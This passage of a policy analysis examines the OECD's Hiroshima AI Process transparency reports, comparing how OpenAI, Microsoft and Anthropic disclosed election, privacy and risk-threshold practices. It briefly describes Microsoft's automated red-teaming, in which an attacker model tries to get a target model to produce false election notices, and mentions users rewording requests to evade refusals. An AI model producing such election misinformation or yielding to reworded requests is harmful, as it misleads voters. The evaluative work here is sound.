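The OECD may delist an organization that turns out to be outside the eligible countries, goes more than a year without reporting or misses a deadline for extra information. It may also delist an organization if it finds that it has acted inconsistently with its report or knowingly given false information. OECD staff do not verify the answers, so evidence of either would probably have to come from journalists, researchers or employees. The FAQ describes no procedure for complaints.

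This last ground applies only to what a company has chosen to write. A company could lose its listing if it promises to block cloned voices of candidates and then doesn't, but it avoids that risk if it writes nothing about elections. This gives companies an incentive, though probably a small one, to answer vaguely.

### The dispute over open questions and rankings

For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff from 11 organizations (seven Japanese companies and four American ones) among the first 19 to report. Most had written their company's answers. Many found the purpose of some questions unclear and did not know how much detail to give. They were unsure whether to describe one model or the whole company, and those whose companies both develop and use AI did not know which role to answer for.

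Some interviewees also saw a benefit in the vagueness. Because the OECD defined "advanced AI systems" broadly, companies that work with small language models or build on other developers' open models could take part. A stricter form might have produced fewer reports, mostly from large developers.

Ranking was more contentious. When the three researchers presented evaluation criteria and a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, some participants objected strongly. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, they worried that ranking could "penalise honesty and deter participation". For example, a company that disclosed a 2% failure rate in its election tests might look worse than a rival that had run no tests. Ema and her colleagues came to share this concern. They cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it,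 and want outside audits kept separate from the reporting process.

The companies have an interest in avoiding a ranking. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study, notes that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices, and that a company with better practices than its rivals gets less credit for them when outsiders can't see the difference. The study drew on interviews, the reports and 110 survey responses, some of them from researchers, policymakers and advocacy groups.

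The study recommends a mix of structured and open questions, more quantitative measures, and guidance suited to a company's size and role. It also recommends that the OECD provide examples of good answers and perhaps set minimum expectations. A report might have to explain, for instance, which types of harm the company's safeguards address, who makes decisions in high-risk situations, and how independent the safety teams are from the product teams. The study says companies should write their answers in the form itself, because linked pages can change or disappear, and identify any parts that outsiders have audited, with the auditor's name, the date and the findings. It cautions that too many detailed questions would discourage small companies. The OECD estimates that the questionnaire takes three to four hours to complete.

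Version 2.0 adopts several of these ideas, including the separate roles and the tick-boxes. It also asks who has the authority to release a model and what evidence they need. These changes should make reports easier to compare, but they help little with the democracy item as long as no question covers it.

The objection to ranking is convincing against a single score for companies as different as a telecommunications operator and an AI lab, but much weaker against asking every company the same factual question. The OECD could bring back the 2024 pilot's list of seven risks and ask whether the company has tested for each one, how, and if not, why not. A small company that only uses other firms' models could answer in a line or two, and nobody would have to assign a score.

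## What developers have reported

The OECD published 25 reports on the Code in 2025. It published another 31 on 2 October 2026, from organizations that had answered version 2.0 between June and September, and four more in November.

Studies of the first round give different totals because the reports arrived over more than ten months. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, from September 2025, covers the 20 organizations that had filed by the end of May. Bogen and colleagues counted 24, which was the total once the Japanese company ABEJA had filed on 18 November. The Indian IT company Infosys filed the 25th report on 29 December.

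Nine of the 24 organizations in the Brookings study were Japanese, seven were American and none was French. In 2026, under France's G7 presidency, nine of the 31 reporting organizations were French. Many of the organizations don't train large models, including RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and a Korean preparatory school that has reported twice. For threats to democracy, the number of organizations matters less than whether the few companies with the most capable and most widely used models took part.

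| Developer | Reported in 2025 | On the OECD's list of pledges, May 2026 | Reported by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | No | No |

The table has "probably" for Google because the company's name seems to have dropped out of two OECD lists. The OECD's list of reports has one American entry each year without a company name, and OECD (2025) named Google among the first reporters. The alphabetical list of pledges in OECD (2026) has a blank between Fujitsu and H Company, where Google would fall.

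The OECD named more than 50 organizations that had promised a report under version 2.0, and about 20 of them had filed by the end of November. Amazon and Mistral had not, but they could still file in time for the OECD's next study, which will cover reports received by 15 January 2027. About two-thirds of the 25 organizations that reported in 2025 have reported again.

### What three companies wrote about elections

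OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all filed reports in April 2025, and their answers differ most on elections. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has an entry on "election integrity" under the question about systemic risks. Most of the entry sets rules for users, who may not use ChatGPT for political campaigning or build tools that impersonate candidates or institutions such as local governments. OpenAI also forbids using people's biometric data to infer their political opinions.

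OpenAI reports that it trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for targeted political persuasion and attaches provenance metadata to AI-generated content using the C2PA industry standard. Public figures can ask the company not to let its models generate their likeness. OpenAI also reports disrupting covert influence operations in which people used its models to support deceptive activity online.

These measures fit the Code's example of disinformation well, and the ban on impersonation would cover a cloned voice telling people not to vote. But OpenAI gives no figures in the entry, such as how often ChatGPT refuses requests for targeted persuasion or how often users get around a refusal by rewording the request. OpenAI also says it "currently" applies the campaigning rule, so it could drop the rule later.

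Microsoft describes an actual test. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) explains that in 2024 the company added "election-critical information" to the risks that it measures automatically. The system has three parts: the model under test, an AI model that plays a hostile user, and an AI model that acts as judge. For an election, a test might run like this:

1. The model playing the user tries to get something harmful out of the model under test, such as a notice that gives the wrong election day.
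2. The two models exchange messages, and Microsoft collects many such conversations into a test set.
3. The judge model reads each conversation and labels it, following instructions that human experts have written.
4. Microsoft compares a sample of the labels with labels from people. Where the two differ, it adjusts the judge's instructions.
5. Microsoft calculates measures of risk from the labeled conversations, for example the share that contain a false notice, and uses them to decide what to fix.

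The method can run far more conversations than human testers could, and comparing the judge's labels with human ones is a sensible check. But because the test is built around attacks by hostile users, it could miss accidental errors about voting. The judge would also need the correct voting dates and rules for each place, and Microsoft doesn't explain where it would get them. The description of the method includes no results. Microsoft does acknowledge that many widely used benchmarks "fail to translate well to real-world settings".

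Microsoft put its wider account of the 2024 elections in section 5 of the form, which covers labeling and provenance, while OpenAI put its account in section 1.

Anthropic's answers do not mention elections, democracy or disinformation. Most answers in the ten-page report direct the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a set of pages on its website. Anthropic answers the question on research into "bias and disinformation" by listing five sections of the Hub, without saying which deals with disinformation.

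### What they wrote about privacy and human rights

OpenAI reports that it protects privacy by filtering its training data to remove, among other things, websites that mainly collect personal information. It then trains its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, even when that information is already on the public web. Besides preventing leaks of training data, such refusals can stop a stalker from using a chatbot to gather scattered public facts about one person.

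It would do less against a government that already has the records, such as an agency that buys location data and asks a model to find everyone who attended a protest. OpenAI's ban on inferring political opinions from biometric data covers sorting faces in a crowd by likely party, but that particular rule would not cover inferring them from purchases or travel.

Microsoft requires additional review of "sensitive uses", which it defines as those that could significantly affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. A team planning such a use must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI. Of the measures in the three reports, this is the most like human rights due diligence, since it starts with the people a product might affect. In the answer describing this process, Microsoft doesn't give the number of uses the office has reviewed or turned down, so an outsider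 can't judge how strict the review is.

For privacy, too, Anthropic links to its website. The links may lead to better information than a short answer could hold, and they save a company from repeating itself in every questionnaire. But the April 2025 report refers to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic updates the Hub with each new model, so a reader who follows the links in late 2026 may find a description of different models and safeguards.

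Telecommunications operators and IT services firms make up a good part of the Japanese contingent. According to Bogen and colleagues, these companies instead described their existing ethics committees, security procedures and legal reviews, and fitted AI into them. Their answers were thorough and methodical but included little about dangers specific to the most advanced models, which is reasonable for companies that mostly run other firms' models. As a result, the first round's evidence on election threats comes largely from a few American developers.

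### Which risks can stop a release

OpenAI and Microsoft both describe capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must act before going further. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a model rated "High" and before it further develops a model rated "Critical". According to the OECD's summary of the first round, organizations building highly capable models commonly use such thresholds.

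The risk thresholds that OpenAI and Microsoft used in 2025 did not cover threats to democracy. The evaluations OpenAI lists under its system concern chemical and biological dangers, cybersecurity and models acting autonomously. Microsoft's system covers weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk under this system that it can't reduce enough, but its report contains no equivalent promise for a model that deceives voters. Both companies address election risks through rules for users, training models to refuse some requests, monitoring and product tests.

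OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, included persuasion as one of its tracked categories. OpenAI removed it in a revision dated 15 April 2025, the day it filed its Hiroshima report, and chose to rely on usage rules and investigations of misuse instead.

The pattern has weakened since then. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has risk tiers for "harmful manipulation" as well as for cyber offense, weapons and loss of control. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to consider these same four risks, so EU rules are the most likely reason for the change. If so, the EU's specific requirements led to a change that the G7's more general code had not.

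The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades the leading developers in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index credits Google DeepMind with a similar change, adding manipulation to its safety framework. It also recommends that the company make its thresholds measurable. A threshold for manipulation is much less useful if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. The index also finds it unclear which body inside the company could halt a release independently of its executives.

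Manipulation is only part of the democracy and human rights item. A manipulation tier would cover a chatbot that deceives or pressures people on a large scale, but it probably wouldn't cover accidental errors about polling dates, and it has little to do with surveillance.

There are good reasons to treat threats to democracy differently from weapons. A model that helps a novice make a pathogen is dangerous whoever the novice is, and a developer can test for that before release. Writing a deceptive leaflet takes the same skill as writing an honest one, and the harm depends on who sends it, to whom, and how many others are doing the same. Monitoring can reveal a network of fake accounts that testing the model alone would miss. A strict limit on persuasive ability could also rule out nearly every current model, because AI has already out-argued champion debaters in experiments.

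However, much of this applies to cyberattacks too, and both companies have thresholds for those. Attackers and the people who repair software use the same skill to find flaws. Experiments with chatbots have also shown that persuasion isn't especially hard to measure.

Usage rules work only while the developer controls access, so they offer little protection once anyone can download a model. Monitoring for violations usually detects a deception after it has begun, which may be too late in the last days before a vote.

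On balance, the arguments for different treatment justify a different kind of threshold, but they don't justify having no threshold. OpenAI can still release a model it rates "High" once adequate safeguards are in place. A developer could apply the same idea to elections, for instance by requiring extra monitoring and a test for false claims once a model is more persuasive than a typical campaign worker. Developers could leave privacy and surveillance to rules about use, because the danger depends more on the customer's data and powers than on the model's capabilities.

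### How informative the answers are

The OECD and the Brookings researchers read mostly the same first-round reports, but the OECD's assessment was more positive. It found that many organizations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, and that larger technology firms were ahead in assessing dangers to society as a whole. But it also found that few companies beyond some large ones had technical provenance tools such as watermarks, and that organizations worked less with civil society than with governments and universities. This last gap matters for elections because groups that monitor voting are often well placed to notice a problem.

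Bogen and colleagues focused more on whether an outsider could check the companies' answers, and mostly concluded that one could not. Companies tended to write that they had policies on privacy without explaining them. Few described how they obscure personal details in training data or protect what people type into a chatbot. OpenAI's answer on filtering and refusals is more specific than the norm the researchers describe.

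The researchers also found that companies described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures such as error rates or test scores. Most did not clearly separate measures they had in place from ones they were planning or trying out. This is a serious defect for readers interested in elections, who may not be able to tell whether a filter that blocks cloned voices is already protecting voters or is only planned.

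The companies aren't solely to blame for the short answers. Many of the OECD's questions asked only whether an organization did something, so "yes" was a fair answer. The researchers also noticed that some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail in the form, though they could easily have written more, and relied on documents that they publish and control themselves.

Version 2.0's tick-boxes have made some answers easier to count. The OECD began publishing its analyses of the 31 new reports in November 2026, and the second, published on 1 December, covers AI agents. Of the 31 organizations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those report specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessments that also cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. Judging an agent with access to a voter list and a few hundred social media accounts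 would require this broader assessment.

The OECD has no comparable figures for disinformation because the form has no question that would produce them. The figures on agents are also based only on what organizations wrote, so "20 of 26" measures how common a stated practice is, not how well it works.

### Whether companies publish more elsewhere

Companies can reply, with some justification, that it makes no sense to judge them by the Hiroshima report, the shortest of the many documents they publish. OpenAI's tiers for manipulation, for example, are in its governance framework.

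Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) has a chapter called "AI strengthens democracy and global stability", a subject missing from the company's Hiroshima answers of the year before. The chapter is about two pages long and is one of five in which Anthropic assesses progress towards its own goals. Its title describes a benefit the company hopes to bring about, whereas the Code is concerned with harm. A company can do a great deal for democracy through one project while its main product causes harm, for example by giving voters the wrong election date.

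Microsoft's other reports are more useful on human rights in general than on elections. Its *Human Rights Transparency Report 2025* (2025) treats responsible AI as one of the company's main human rights issues, and digital safety and privacy as another. It also has a section on grievance mechanisms (channels for people to complain of harm), which the Code doesn't ask for.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) highlights a new red-teaming alliance with 18 universities on six continents, policies on sensitive conversations between people and AI, training for older adults on AI-enabled fraud, and better performance in languages that are scarce in training data. The language improvements could help voters who ask about an election in a minority language, and the universities might well test for political deception, but neither is an election test, and Microsoft doesn't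 present them as one.

Companies do publish more elsewhere, but the extra material is hard to compare. OpenAI's material concerns levels of risk, Anthropic's concerns progress towards a goal, and Microsoft's covers a year of work across the whole company. According to IT Brief Australia, Microsoft, which took part in the task force that developed version 2.0, calls the lack of consistent measurement a major gap in the sector and argues that nobody can properly assess progress while each organization measures in its own way.
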